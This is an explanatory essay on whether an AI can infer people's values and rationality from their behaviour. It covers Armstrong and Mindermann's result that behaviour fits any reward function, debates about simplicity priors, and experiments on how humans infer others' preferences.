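# Can an AI be given the human ability to judge rationality and values?

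## What it means to judge someone's rationality and values

People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they go about getting it. For example, someone might say that a friend wants to save money but is bad at it. This remark describes both her values and her rationality. Her values are whatever she wants, moral or not, and her rationality is how well her choices serve those wants. Most adults make such remarks without effort and expect their listeners to understand them, and often to agree. This ability interests researchers who want AI systems to act on people's behalf, because a system that assumed people want whatever they habitually do would help the friend spend the money she wants to save.

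Each half of the remark depends on the other. Suppose the friend is paid on the first of the month and has spent all her pay by the twenty-fifth. Her bank statements would look the same if she loved shopping and cared nothing for a reserve, in which case she would be managing her money perfectly. Calling the overspending a mistake therefore assumes that she wants to save, but inferring that she wants to save from a record in which she never does assumes that the overspending is a mistake. Other evidence helps, such as her complaining about her balance, or opening a savings account and forgetting about it. But the listener still has to judge, without help from the bank statements, that the complaint is sincere and reflects her wants better than the shopping does.

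### A vocabulary for the two halves

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a few formal terms that separate what an agent wants from how competent it is. They start with the *policy*, a description of what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. The friend's policy covers what she would do with a lottery win as well as what she does with her wages. A *reward function* represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. They use values from −1 to 1, so for the friend, putting fifty pounds aside might score 0.6 and buying a coat 0.1.

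The *planner* is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including every bias and limitation. For example, a planner that gives too much weight to whatever is in the shop window leads someone who wants to save to spend all their money. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. A pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is a *decomposition* of the policy. The friend's spending has at least two decompositions: an impulsive planner with a wish to save, and a flawless planner with a love of shopping.

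A planner accepts any reward function as input, so the verdict "she is bad at it" also implies something about how she would behave if she had goals unrelated to money. If she wanted to run a marathon, for example, the same pull towards whatever is in front of her would presumably spoil her training. The planner also has to include her false beliefs. Everyday explanations often mention a belief separately (she overspent because she thought the rent had already gone out), but in this two-part scheme the error is another part of how she turns wants into actions.

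A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from rational choice, not a random slip. Armstrong and Mindermann's main example is anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. In experiments by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Random slips would have raised some offers and lowered others regardless of the digits.

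The last term is the *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a want or a mistake that cannot be learned by observing behaviour. "If she regrets a purchase, the purchase was a mistake" is one example, since a complete film of her buying the coat and regretting it would not contain the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann strengthen the point by supposing that the observer knows the policy perfectly. This observer can already predict everything the friend will do, so watching her for longer teaches nothing, and the only task left is to divide the known behaviour into wants and competence.

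### Reading wants from behaviour

Economists and computer scientists have mostly avoided the circularity of inferring a person's wants and rationality from each other by assuming in advance how the person turns wants into actions. Under that assumption, the person's actions are evidence of what they want.

In economics the best-known version is revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. It assumes that people choose rationally. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee instead, her choice reveals that she prefers tea, and an economist can combine many such choices into a ranking without asking her anything. The choices must be consistent. If she picks tea over coffee one day and coffee over tea the next, at the same prices and with the same budget, either her tastes have changed or she has violated the assumption of rationality. The theory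 cannot represent someone who wants something but is bad at getting it. If a woman could have saved but spent instead, the theory implies that she preferred to spend. Armstrong and Mindermann accept revealed preference as an often workable approximation, but they object that failing to reach an achievable goal does not imply that the person wanted to fail. Behavioural economists have made similar criticisms, and other economists have answered them.

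The machine-learning counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding the reward function that someone's behaviour serves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the system learns, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann mention three circumstances in which learning a reward function is better than simply copying the behaviour: when the machine must outperform the human, when it must work in new environments, and when people need to be able to interpret what it has learned. For example, a system that copied the friend's policy would overspend exactly as she does, but one that knew her reward function could find a better way to save than she has.

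The early algorithms, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and by Pieter Abbeel and Ng in 2004, searched for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That treats the person as close to a perfect planner. Later work relaxed the assumption, and most methods now follow Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who in 2008 supposed that people are *noisily* rational. On their model the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

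P(action) ∝ exp(value of action)

Better actions are more likely but not certain. If saving is worth one unit more to the friend than spending, she saves about 73 per cent of the time and spends the other 27 per cent, so the algorithm does not infer from an occasional splurge that she has no interest in saving.

The model can go wrong when the mistakes repeat. Suppose that she overspends in eleven months out of twelve. The model produces odds of eleven to one only if the value of spending exceeds the value of saving by the natural logarithm of 11, about 2.4 units, so the algorithm returns a strong taste for shopping. Another ten years of similar statements would only make the estimate firmer. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman with showing in 2015 that noisy rationality can fail in this way, because human errors are systematic and do not cancel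 out. The model still does well on many well-specified problems and explains some sets of human data better than its rivals, but it goes wrong in cases where a friend would say that she wants to do something but is bad at it.

### The question on the forum

The natural next step is to infer the planner together with the reward function, instead of treating the planner as fixed. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, explored this in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an October 2017 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He concluded that, without further assumptions, behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

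His opening example is an agent called H in a world with three buttons. H presses the first button until an outsider presses the third, marked X. H then switches to the second button, and switches back if the outsider presses X again. H might want to press the first button, in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case X releases it from tiresome social obligations. Or X might change which of the two buttons gives H pleasure, in which case H acts rationally throughout. Someone who knows H's entire program could still give any of these three interpretations.

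Armstrong observed that people still say a great deal about one another's desires and lapses. He asked what structure they must be assuming and whether an AI could assume it too.

Readers who replied to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* applied the puzzle to ordinary cases. One pointed out that a man can know he went to the shop for milk, even though some theory could explain the trip by his abhorrence of milk. Another asked about a man who sets out for milk, keeps coming home with sweets as well, and never acknowledges a compulsion. The reply was that he obviously wants both, and other people can notice the second want even if he does not, or that he might be lying because he thinks a liking for sweets lowers his status. The readers had explained the same behaviour as a compulsion, an unnoticed want and a concealed want, without needing more evidence about the man.

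One commenter in the same discussion compared wants and intentions to baldness. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald man may have, but people can usually tell whether a given man is bald. The person who replied, evidently Armstrong since the reply promised further posts on the subject, called this fascinating. He asked what happens in human minds that lets people speak about the values and rationality of others as well as their own, and "can we copy that into an AI somehow?"

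Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter who read the post as a serious setback for aligning AI with human values proposed uploading a human mind into a computer instead of trying to extract values from it. The reply, again almost certainly Armstrong's, was that people can and do judge rationality and values, so there was no reason AIs had to fail at it.

Someone then asked how he knew that people do this, and suggested that they might instead make judgements about predicted behaviour and then "retrofit stories about rationality and values" onto it. On that view, the friend's acquaintances expect her to be broke by the twenty-fifth because they have seen it happen before, and only afterwards add that she wants to save but is bad at it.

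One tentative answer to how we know that people judge rationality and values was introspection. The objection was that introspection is suspect in these matters and can't be used on other people. The defender of introspection replied that making these judgements is standard practice, and that anyone can observe it in real time because none of it is unconscious or hidden. Other people also behave as if they make such judgements, and say so openly when they complain that someone's conduct makes no sense.

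This defence shows less than it seems to. Anyone can observe without introspection that people voice such verdicts, and the sceptic could accept this and still hold that the prediction came first. The sceptic's second point is not quite right either, because a woman who judges her neighbour can attend to her own judging even though she cannot look into the neighbour's head. But she may notice her verdict without noticing the steps that led to it or their order, and finding out the order takes experiments.

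The dispute also involves separate questions that are easy to confuse. The retrofitting objection is about psychology, or what people do when they judge. It doesn't settle whether their judgements can be right. A verdict about a friend could be true even if it came after the prediction, or false even if it guided the prediction. There may also be nothing in the friend for the verdict to describe correctly. Another commenter on the post took roughly that view, saying that there are actions, claims about actions and electrical potentials in brains, and that "values" is a convenient way of describing them.

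Whether a machine can reproduce the judgement is a third question, and answering one of the others does not necessarily settle it. A system might learn to say the same things about the friend as her acquaintances do, even if there is no fact about what she wants. Or people might be right about her in a way that no programmer knows how to put into code. Armstrong and Mindermann draw one connection between the questions. Their result applies to human observers as much as to artificial ones, so if people often agree in their verdicts, they must share normative assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. A machine would need those assumptions too. Armstrong later told a critic that he was looking for a way to make inverse reinforcement learning work and did not want to discard it.

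He argues in the thread that AIs need not fail at this because people manage it. Whether that follows therefore depends on what "fail" means. If it means not matching what people say, then people's judgments are the standard, and the friend's acquaintances can check the AI's answers. If it means being wrong about what the friend wants, the acquaintances' agreement is only evidence, and someone has to show that they were right.

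## Why behaviour alone does not settle the judgement

Suppose a box of chocolates is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 12. Before she decides, she writes down a number, as people do in anchoring experiments, and her estimate of the box's value rises by a tenth of that number. If she writes 80, she values the box at 10 + 8 = 18 and buys it. If she writes 10, she values it at 10 + 1 = 11 and declines. Most people would say that writing 80 misled her into paying 12 for something worth 10 to her.

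Someone who saw only her behaviour would know that she buys after writing 80 and declines after writing 10, but not that the box is worth 10 to her. Other wants would explain the same choices. She might enjoy buying things when a large number is fresh in her mind, in which case the box is worth 18 to her after she writes 80 and she has made no mistake. Or the box might be worth more than 12 to her all along, and she tends to act against her own interests. An AI that shopped for her would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted.

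| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | AI after 80 | AI after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Not to pay 12 for this box | Sensibly, but the number sways her | Declines | Declines |
| Fully rational | To buy after 80 and decline after 10 | Perfectly | Buys | Declines |
| Negated | To have the box, even at 12 | Against her wants, and the number sways her | Buys | Buys |
| Fully anti-rational | To decline after 80 and buy after 10 | She always takes the worst option | Declines | Buys |
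| Indifferent | Nothing | The same way whatever she wants | No reason for either | No reason for either |

The first four rows cover every combination of buying and declining in the two situations, and her behaviour rules out none of them. The choice matters to her. If the bias reading is right, an AI that always buys costs her 2 per box. If the box really is worth 18 to her after she writes 80, an AI that never buys deprives her of a gain of 6 per box.

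People routinely accept explanations with the same form as the fully rational reading, even though that reading may look like a trick. *Anchoring vs taste* describes an agent who watches a film in which someone spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. The agent will pay £1 for a bar of chocolate after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another film, someone bites into the bar, and the agent will pay £3 if it contains nuts and £1 if it doesn't. In both cases, something the agent has just seen changes what it will pay by £2. The behaviour has the same structure, but people call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste.

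### Any reward function fits any behaviour

At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann presented a proof that the buyer's case is typical. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. With such a planner, the buyer would take the chocolates after writing 80 even if chocolate made her ill.

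The buyer's behaviour does rule out some planners, such as one that never buys chocolates under any reward function. But each remaining planner produces her policy under at least one reward function, and her behaviour rules out no reward functions.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, doubling every reward changes no choices and does no harm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a less trivial case in which the researcher knows the planner, the effects of each action and how much the person discounts the future. Even then, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", roughly a bonus for arriving in a situation with a matching deduction for leaving it. Observing a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments can remove this ambiguity. Observing more environments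 cannot help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores its reward function fits the behaviour in every environment.

The theorem would matter less if all these reward functions recommended similar actions. To measure how far apart they are, Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret*, the value that a policy loses, by the standard of some reward function, compared with the best available policy:

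Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R)

Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that, whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

A single choice between buying and declining shows where the half comes from. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2, when the AI takes an option worth −1 and the other was worth 1. An AI that always buys risks a regret of 2. An AI that tosses a coin gets 0 on average when it could have had 1, so its expected regret is 1 whichever option is better, and no other policy can guarantee a lower one. This bound describes the worst case, and an AI with some reason to think certain reward functions more likely than others could do much better on average.

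### Why another experiment would not settle it

A cleverly designed experiment might provide such a reason. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines someone bidding for chocolate in an auction whose rules reward honest bids. The auctioneer mentions a random number first, then calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". A bidder who prefers milk chocolate bids more for it, and so does one who prefers dark chocolate but is strongly swayed by the pleasant associations of "sweet". Armstrong adds a third bidder, whose enjoyment really depends on the description. Each of the three may bid close to the random number either because of anchoring bias or because they enjoy naming prices near it. All six combinations produce the same bids.

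If the bidder could choose the number herself, someone who enjoys matching it would pick a low one, to get the enjoyment while bidding less. Someone with an anchoring bias would pick the amount she already meant to bid, so that the number wouldn't shift her bid, or pick at random if she didn't know about the bias. If she picks at random, we can still call her fully rational only by assuming she has another desire, such as to answer at random when someone asks her for a number. This seems contrived, but Armstrong replies that it seems so only because we already assume a good deal about people, for example that they want more money and that they either know about anchoring or think the number irrelevant.

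This reply successfully defends the theorem, because the observer in the theorem knows the whole policy and so already has the result of every experiment. Armstrong also claims that a growing list of strange wants is simpler than a bias, but the reply does not show this, and the claim needs its own argument.

The buyer's remarks about herself need interpreting too, like the friend's complaints about her bank balance. Armstrong made this point in a later online discussion, when a commenter suggested that a decomposition should also have to fit remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Looking inside her head would provide more information than her behaviour does, but that information would come without labels. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong drew a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences feed into action, and pointed out that someone who saw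 it without the labels could swap the two. Daniel Filan asked whether the problem came from counting anything that affects decisions as a preference. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was necessary. He said that assumptions about the agent's structure remove a huge number of possibilities, but not nearly enough.

### Why simplicity does not pick the sensible reading

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. The paper's main result is that this rule does not eliminate a planner that ignores its reward function.

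The paper measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list could print it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate decompositions, which fit the behaviour perfectly but say nothing plausible about the person. They correspond to three rows of the table:

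- In the indifferent pair, the reward function is zero everywhere and the planner outputs π whatever it receives.
- In the fully rational pair, the reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to any other. The planner is "greedy", meaning that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- In the fully anti-rational pair, the reward function is −R_π and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

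Each of the three degenerate pairs is easy to build from any other pair that fits the behaviour. Let K be the length in bits of the program for the simplest pair that fits. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. If those lines add at most c bits, each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K + c. No pair that fits has a complexity below K, so all three are within c bits of the minimum.

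The value of c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible decomposition and every other pair needs a huge program. A pair's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "c-reasonable" languages, in which turning one pair into a degenerate or negated one adds at most c bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since finding the highest-scoring action takes little more than a loop and a comparison. But Armstrong and Mindermann leave how small c must be to intuition.

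The same reasoning covers the negated reading. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that −p does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

and the pair (−p, −R) fits whatever behaviour (p, R) fits. The two differ only by a couple of minus signs. If the sensible pair says that the buyer loses 2 by buying the box, the negated pair says that she gains 2, and their complexities are almost the same.

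Other measures of simplicity run into similar problems. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the fully rational pair, because the greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action to find the best one under R_π, while the indifferent pair runs it only once. But the fully rational pair can be almost as fast if the planner may read the reward function's source code, recognise the policy inside it and run that directly. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs, but a new one can meet the requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the fully rational pair in the rest.

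### The conjecture and Kokotajlo's objection

None of this shows how complex the sensible decomposition is. If it were the simplest pair, a search for the simplest pair would find it, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex than the simplest pair. They call a decomposition sensible if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, but they have no formal definition, and having one would probably already solve the problem.

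They give three arguments for the conjecture. First, a sensible decomposition needs exact figures for every bias, including how strong anchoring is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, it involves choices that the behaviour does not determine, since people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, judge the same conduct differently. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants and biases from behaviour.

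Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the sensible decomposition could be enormously complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, because human behaviour is enormously complex too. The shortest program for the buyer's behaviour might contain her actual wants and biases and work out what she does from them. Every degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair, because it would need that program to produce the policy.

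He also argued that the same reasoning would rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions. The initial state could be empty and a law could list everything that happens, or the initial state could contain the whole history and the laws could do nothing. Physics is also complicated and unfinished, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding its laws.

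Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, and someone who knows the buyer's policy can already predict what she will do. Separating her wants from her mistakes is a further step with a different purpose. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* describes that purpose as finding out what people prefer in order to satisfy those preferences. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also take a further step. They want to know, for instance, what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, and a law that merely lists events gives useless answers to such questions.

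A sensible decomposition determines a *bias function*, which measures how far the person falls short of her own wants in each situation. For the chocolate buyer it is 2 after she writes 80 and 0 after she writes 10, and for a real person it would be vastly more complicated. The degenerate pairs have trivial bias functions, with no loss anywhere or the same loss at every step. Armstrong's main reply was that a program for the sensible pair therefore has to contain enough information to produce both the policy and a complicated bias function. He compared this to compressed files, where a file that unpacks into two largely independent pictures has to be bigger than one that unpacks into only the first.

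Kokotajlo said that this assumed what it was meant to prove. He argued that if the shortest program for the policy already works through the person's wants and biases, the second picture needs almost no code beyond the first. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but said that the claim needed support and that the lack of a known method was evidence against it. They did not resolve the disagreement.

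Kokotajlo has the stronger argument here. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, regardless of how long it takes to run. "Find the shortest program that generates this behaviour and read the wants out of it" is a short instruction that nobody could carry out, so the failure of philosophers and economists to find a usable method is weak evidence that no short one exists. The existence of extra information doesn't settle the matter either, because the amount matters. For example, choosing one of the six combinations in the chocolate auction takes only log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

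The negated pair is a harder problem for him. He replied that one can add a pointless twist to any theory, but that a search for the simplest theory never selects the twisted version. That reply works if the twisted version is longer. But an engineer can write the same controller to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost, and neither takes more code. Even if the shortest program for the buyer's behaviour contained a table of numbers for her options, we could not tell from its length whether high numbers marked what she wanted or what she wanted to avoid.

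Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity was not enough, though for other reasons. He expected the simplest account of a person to have many components rather than divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, so people would have to argue about which components an AI should serve. But he also described a case in which simplicity seems to work. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. One can explain each lapse separately, or suppose that he wants his friends to think he cares. If people prefer the second explanation because it is simpler, Occam's razor plays some part in how they judge what someone wants.

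### Whether a few obvious assumptions would do

A more practical objection is that nobody would rely on simplicity alone. One reader of Armstrong's forum post described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. The fully anti-rational reading would mean that he wanted to stab himself, and the indifferent reading that he didn't care. He thought this was reason enough to discard both, and that a modest number of similar examples would rule out most of the dangerous alternatives.

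Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reading is easy to reject, but he was concerned about how many remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He argued that each further assumption removes some and leaves others that are nearly as bad, so anyone who removes them all has in effect been "hand-crafting" the right reward function "in totality". The reader objected that each test rejects large groups of reward functions at once, and sketched a scoring rule that rewarded accurate predictions and penalised complexity. The two did not reach agreement. Armstrong wanted to see the constraints written out in full and suspected that they would then look less obvious.

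The chocolate buyer shows how an AI could go wrong by assuming that people usually act in line with their wants. Suppose she writes each number from 1 to 100 once. Her estimate exceeds 12 whenever the number is above 20, so she buys 80 times. On the bias reading, all 80 purchases are mistakes, but on the negated reading, she wants the box and gets it 80 times out of 100. The assumption therefore favours the negated reading, and an AI that relied on it would always buy. Evidence from the rest of her life might correct the error, but only with another assumption about which of her choices to trust. One commenter raised a larger version of the problem. If human actions were making a terrible future more likely for reasons nobody yet understood, an AI that assumed people were good at getting what they want might conclude that they wanted that future.

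Someone might not have to specify every want by hand, because one assumption can settle many cases. The assumption that people do not care about numbers they have just happened to write down, for example, settles the buyer's case and many others. Armstrong hoped that a small initial set of assumptions would let an AI use existing psychology research for the rest. The number of assumptions required depends on how much each one rules out, which the theorem does not determine.

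### What people must already share

People nevertheless agree on many judgements. According to *Three anchorings*, almost everyone agrees that being influenced by the digits of one's social security number is a bias, and nobody argues that people really value naming prices close to numbers they have recently heard. *Humans interpreting humans* adds that anyone who calls this a bias is projecting their own standard of rationality onto the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation.

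People must share something, because the buyer's behaviour alone cannot lead several observers to the same reward function. Even if Kokotajlo is right about simplicity, they need at least an assumption that excludes the negated reading. How much more they need depends on whether the conjecture holds. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that separating wants from mistakes is simple for someone with a human theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others) and complex for anyone without it. On that view, the human brain is like a programming language in which the sensible decomposition happens to be short.

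People could still have learned the assumptions by observing others. A child who hears adults say "you don't really want that, you're just tired" can learn when they say it, just as she learns when they say "thank you". The theorem does not rule this out, because saying these things is itself behaviour. An observer who knew everyone's policy would know what each person would say about the woman who bought chocolates after writing 80.

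Armstrong claimed in his 2020 talk that nobody can deduce the human theory of mind merely by observing humans, because anyone who could would have solved the problem of inferring preferences. This conflates learning what people would judge with learning whether to rely on their judgement. An AI could learn from observation that people would call the purchase a mistake, but no amount of observation would give it a reason to treat their verdict as a guide to what the buyer wants.

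## How people work out what others want and how well they pursue it

Without further assumptions, a person's behaviour is consistent with any set of wants, yet a bystander can often tell within seconds what a stranger wants. Researchers have two main accounts of how people do this. On the *inverse planning* account, observers have a rough theory of how wants and beliefs produce actions, and use it to reason backwards from what someone did to what that person must have wanted. On the *simulation* account, observers imagine being in the other person's situation and use their own decision-making to work out what would make them act the same way.

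### Reasoning backwards from a choice

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that predicts actions from wants and beliefs a forward model, and a model that infers wants and beliefs from actions an inverse model. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, turns a forward model into an inverse one. Let u stand for the numbers that describe what a person wants, and β for how reliably she acts on them. Then

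P(u, β | action) ∝ P(action | u, β) × P(u, β)

The last factor is what the observer believed about the person before seeing her act. The factor before it is the forward model, which is usually the noisy choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning with β added:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility of action)

When β is large, the person almost always takes her best option. When β is zero, she chooses at random. When β is negative, she favours her worse options and so systematically defeats her own aims.

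Suppose a woman walks past café A and goes on to café B. Reaching A takes 1 unit of effort and reaching B takes 3. If she values A at 2 and B at 5, the cafés are worth 1 and 2 to her after subtracting the effort, and with β = 1 she chooses B with probability e² / (e¹ + e²), or 0.73. If her values are the other way round, A is worth 4 and B −1, and the probability falls to 0.007. An observer who began with even odds between these two possibilities should now be 99 per cent confident that she prefers B.

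That confidence depends on assuming that β is positive. If the observer thinks β = −1 is just as likely as β = 1, there are four readings, each with a starting probability of one quarter:

| Reading | Chance that she chooses B | Probability after she does |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers B, acts on her wants | 0.731 | 0.37 |
| Prefers B, defeats her own aims | 0.269 | 0.13 |
| Prefers A, acts on her wants | 0.007 | 0.003 |
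| Prefers A, defeats her own aims | 0.993 | 0.50 |

The two readings on which she prefers B have a combined probability of 0.50, so the observer has learned nothing about which café she likes. Changing the values would not help, because with two options the chance of choosing B under β = 1 and the chance under β = −1 add up to 1 whatever the person wants. The inference works only because observers exclude people who systematically defeat their own aims, or at least consider them very rare. If the observer starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that she is such a person, then after seeing her walk to café B once, the observer can still be 98 per cent confident that she prefers B.

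Repeated observations can weaken this conclusion. A woman who values B at only 5 should visit A about a quarter of the time, so after she walks to B fifteen times in a row, the odds are back to about even. The observer can avoid this by supposing that she likes B much more than he first thought, since a value of 10 would make fifteen visits in a row unsurprising. But the same reasoning would lead him to conclude that the friend who overspends loves shopping.

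Judging how reliably someone acts on her wants is harder than judging the wants, because doubling β and halving every utility leaves all the choice probabilities the same. An observer needs a case where the wants are already clear. For example, if two branches of a café sell the same coffee but going to the farther one gives 2 units less utility, someone with β = 1 goes to the nearer branch 88 per cent of the time, and someone with β = 0.1 does so only 55 per cent of the time. A customer who goes to the farther branch half the time is choosing carelessly, unless she has some reason to prefer it, such as enjoying the walk.

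### Food trucks, sweets and slow answers

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this kind of inference as a model of how people understand actions. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, then tested a version that also infers what the person acting believes and has seen.

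In one experiment, sixteen participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared in the animation.

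In the model, the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs and plans an efficient route to the food he wants, with a small penalty for every step. The researchers calculated the probability of his path under many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs, then used Bayes' rule to predict what participants would say. In a second experiment, 176 participants knew which of three food carts the walker preferred and had to work out from his path where the carts stood.

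The researchers also built three rival models. In one, the walker always knows where the trucks are. In another, walking costs him nothing. The last one ignores his mind altogether and uses cues from his movement, such as whether he moved towards a particular truck. This table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

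| Model | Wants | Initial beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model without costs does badly because a detour is good evidence of a want only if the detour takes effort. The movement model predicts belief ratings almost exactly as well as the full model, so those ratings alone give little reason to think that participants were reasoning about the student's plans. The evidence for that comes from the other two columns. The movement model also needed separate fitting for each experiment, with ten weights in the first and 48 in the second.

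The 0.91 for wants comes mostly from broad differences between scenarios. Participants' ratings and the model's predictions both differed sharply between a student who turned back and one who went straight to the near truck. Among scenarios of the same broad type, the model's predictions about wants were almost unrelated to the ratings.

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested inverse planning on a wider range of choices. Participants saw 47 choices between bundles of items, such as sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one item, X. They ranked taking X alone, when the chooser could instead have taken A, B, C or D alone, as the strongest evidence. Taking X, A, B and C together, when the alternative was D alone, ranked fourteenth from the bottom.

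Bayes' rule explains the difference. Suppose X is worth 3 to the chooser if it is her favourite and 1 if not, and each of the other sweets is worth 1. With β = 1, she picks X from the five single sweets with probability 0.65 if it is her favourite and 0.20 if not. Seeing her pick it therefore more than triples the odds that X is her favourite. She picks four sweets including X over one other sweet with probability 0.99 if X is her favourite and 0.95 if not, so seeing that choice barely changes the odds.

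Social psychologists had earlier explained such judgements with rules of thumb, such as that a choice is informative when the chosen option has a feature the others lack. Jern and colleagues object that nobody has a complete list of these rules or a way to settle conflicts between them, whereas inverse planning derives them from one assumption about how people choose. Their model's predictions agreed with participants' rankings, and in a second experiment it predicted a result the older accounts could not explain.

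People also revise their judgements as they see more. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen showed participants series of five pictures in which a robot drove to a red or a blue charging station. In one series, the robot kept choosing the red station, which was always nearer, and only the last picture revealed that it preferred the blue one. The researchers' model accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in participants' ratings without being tuned to them, though its estimates were more cautious than theirs. The study had only ten participants, so the evidence is modest.

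Observers also use timing. Someone who says yes to a film immediately and to a museum after a long pause probably likes the film better. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) models this with a drift diffusion process, in which noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. Evidence tends to build up faster when the preference is stronger, so an observer can infer a strong preference from a quick answer.

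In the first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Their ratings of how strongly the person preferred the chosen item fell by about 2.9 points on a 50-point scale for each extra second the person took. About one participant in ten ignored the time and gave the maximum rating whenever they saw a choice.

In the second experiment, 478 participants saw someone choose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, and then predicted the choice between B and C. The two choices alone don't show which of B and C the person prefers, but the slower decision suggests that the person likes C almost as much as A. Participants leaned towards C by 8 points out of a possible 50. When the person had instead chosen B over A quickly and C over A slowly, participants leaned towards B by 14.5 points. The model predicts equal confidence in these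 two cases, so it gets the direction of people's inferences right but not their strength.

### Judging how well someone chooses

We learn much more from these experiments about how people judge wants than about how they judge competence. Baker and colleagues used a single β for everyone in an experiment and picked the value that best fitted participants' ratings, so β describes how much randomness participants seemed to expect from people in general. They also excluded five of their 78 scenarios from the analysis because the paths did not fit a rational walker, and those are the cases in which an observer might have decided that the student was confused.

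In a third experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants did not expect others to choose perfectly. But someone can expect everyone to make occasional mistakes without being able to tell which of a particular person's choices was a mistake.

Gates and colleagues came closer to studying competence by describing the chooser as either careful or careless. In their model, a careful person waits for more evidence before deciding, so her choice is better evidence of what she likes. In all three experiments on this question, participants inferred stronger preferences when the chooser was careful and when the choice was quick. The model also predicts that speed matters more when the chooser is careful. That effect was clearly absent in one experiment, fell short of significance in another and was weak in the third (p = 0.04).

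A flaw in the materials may partly explain the weak effect. The person in the videos looked attentive even when the accompanying text called them careless, and 44 per cent of participants got too many questions about the description wrong to pass the planned check. But the effect was weakest in the experiment that used only written descriptions, where most participants passed. People may know that both care and speed matter without combining them as the model does.

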